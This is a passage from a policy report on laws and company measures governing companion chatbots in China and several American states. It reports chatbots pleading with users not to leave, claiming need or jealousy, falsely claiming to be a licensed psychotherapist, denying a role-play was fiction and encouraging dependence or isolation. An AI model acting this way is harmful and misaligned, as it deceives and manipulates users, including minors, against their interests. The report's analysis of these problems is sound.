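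Character.AI made the most drastic change. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November, after first limiting those chats to two hours a day. These users could still make stories and videos with its characters. Ending the chats addresses every cause of the behaviour for them, since they have little chance to form a bond with a chatbot that cannot hold an open-ended conversation. However, the change depends on the company identifying minors correctly, and teenagers who lose one companion can look for another on an app with weaker safeguards. To learn whether the change helped, researchers would need to follow the teenagers who lost access, including those who moved to other apps.

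A monitor is also useless if the operator doesn't act on its flags, which the Gavalas complaint alleges was the case at Google. An operator could set a rule in advance, such as starting a fresh context and a review after a third serious flag in a week, and then publish how often it followed the rule.

### Laws that require disclosure

The first American laws on companion chatbots mainly require operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human. New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers users of all ages. New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires the operator to state that the user "is not communicating with a human" at the start of an interaction, though this need not happen more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal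 thoughts and referring users to crisis services. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users cannot sue under the law, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, requires less for adults. The operator must notify them that the chatbot is an AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human, so an app that openly sells AI girlfriends may not need to. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI and, at least every three hours, remind the user of this and suggest a break. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. People injured by a violation can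 sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Senate Bill 243 does not prohibit chatbots from claiming need or jealousy, or from pleading with users to stay. California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025) describes a July draft that required reasonable steps against "engagement-maximizing strategies" that manipulate users emotionally. The legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill.

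The main objection to disclosure is that users already know they are talking to a machine. Carlos knew it, and so did the woman whose companion frightened her by threatening self-harm. Three-hour reminders also miss shorter conversations, such as Roose's two-hour conversation with Bing or those of someone who chats for 20 minutes five times a day.

Disclosure still helps when a chatbot makes false claims about itself. Megan Garcia alleged that her son's companion had claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist, and a general notice at the start of a chat cannot correct such a claim. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) addresses part of this problem by requiring operators in Washington, from 1 January 2027, to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human or producing anything that conflicts with the notice, whatever the user's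 age. The law would probably not cover the "No" that Gemini allegedly gave when Gavalas asked whether they were role-playing, because a chatbot can deny that a love story is fiction without claiming to be human.

### Laws that restrict manipulation

China's rules go further, because they restrict what a companion may do to adults as well as children. Five government agencies issued them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. Article 10 forbids providers to make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users psychologically or induce dependence, according to City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 19 requires providers to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, for example by keyword, and forbids them to obstruct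 the user by continuing the interaction.

If an ordinary goodbye counts as asking to leave, Article 19 would cover "one more thing" as well as emotional pleas such as "I need you". A ban on emotional pleas alone would not cover "one more thing", the line that kept people talking longest in De Freitas's experiment.

Translations of Article 8 differ on whether damaging a user's relationships is a violation by itself. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes a single violation that combines excessively catering to users, inducing dependence or addiction, and damaging their real relationships. City-Yuwa's version reads the same way. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) puts "or" before the last item, which would make undermining a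 relationship a violation by itself. Under the first reading, this clause might not cover a chatbot that persuaded someone to leave a spouse without catering to them or inducing dependence, though a separate ban on manipulating users into unreasonable decisions might apply.

The Chinese rules also require some monitoring. When a provider finds that a user is becoming overly dependent, it must remind the user with a pop-up or similar notice that the content comes from an AI. In City-Yuwa's translation, providers must also give all users a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use, whereas Latham & Watkins apply this requirement only to users who show signs of dependence. If a user's life is in danger, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan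 (about $30,000) even when someone has been harmed, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service.

Several American states have passed bans on manipulation that protect only minors. Washington's law prohibits techniques for keeping a minor in an emotional relationship, including romantic bonding, simulated loneliness or guilt when the user wants to leave, and encouraging secrecy from parents. It also requires hourly notices for minors. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) has a similar rule for when users want to leave, and requires measures against simulated romantic interest or emotional dependence on the user. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*, both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

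| Law | Whom its limits on manipulation protect | Emotional pleas at a goodbye | "One more thing" | Isolating the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Nobody | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| China's rules | All users | Forbids obstructing exit | Probably forbids it | Forbids some forms |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Minors | Requires measures against them | May cover it, as discouraging breaks | Requires measures against outputs "designed to" isolate |
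| Oregon, SB 1546 | Minors | Requires measures against them | Probably no limit | No specific limit |

The word "designed" could lead to legal disputes over what caused a chatbot's reply. If a companion urged a girl in Washington to stop seeing her friends, the operator might argue that the model had picked this up from novels and that nobody had designed the behaviour. Oregon's rule about goodbyes avoids this problem by covering what the chatbot writes, whatever the cause. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in 2027, also avoids it. According to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, the law forbids offering minors a companion if the provider could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions. Almost any language model can play a possessive lover if prompted to, so the law's reach will depend heavily on how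 courts interpret "capable".

New York will add its own ban for minors on 1 January. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that it applies to a dozen kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" and that a violation could lead to damages or an order to shut down the chatbot. According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, these features include flattery, emotional appeals and any suggestion that the AI has a personal relationship with the user. That list is broad enough to cover ordinary warmth. A chatbot that told a lonely teenager "I'm proud of you" might violate the ban, so a cautious operator could make its chatbot cold.

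In September 2026 California's governor signed a law named after Adam Raine that sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. OpenAI supported the law. The alerts will have the same base-rate problem as any other monitor, and a false alarm could reveal a teenager's private conversation to a parent they fear.

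Rules for minors work only if the provider knows who is a minor. Tobey and colleagues explain that most of the state laws apply when the provider knows or has reason to know a user's age, while Colorado and Georgia also require reasonable efforts to estimate it. The laws also differ in whether they cover general-purpose assistants. Oregon's law covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship, partly by asking unprompted emotional questions, so it might not include an assistant like the one Raine used. Washington's law covers human-like systems that can sustain a relationship over several interactions, so it is more likely to include such an assistant.

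States can also use older laws that do not mention companion chatbots. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had violated consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. These laws could matter most for adults, since the new American bans on manipulating minors would not have protected Roose, Carlos or the 36-year-old Gavalas.
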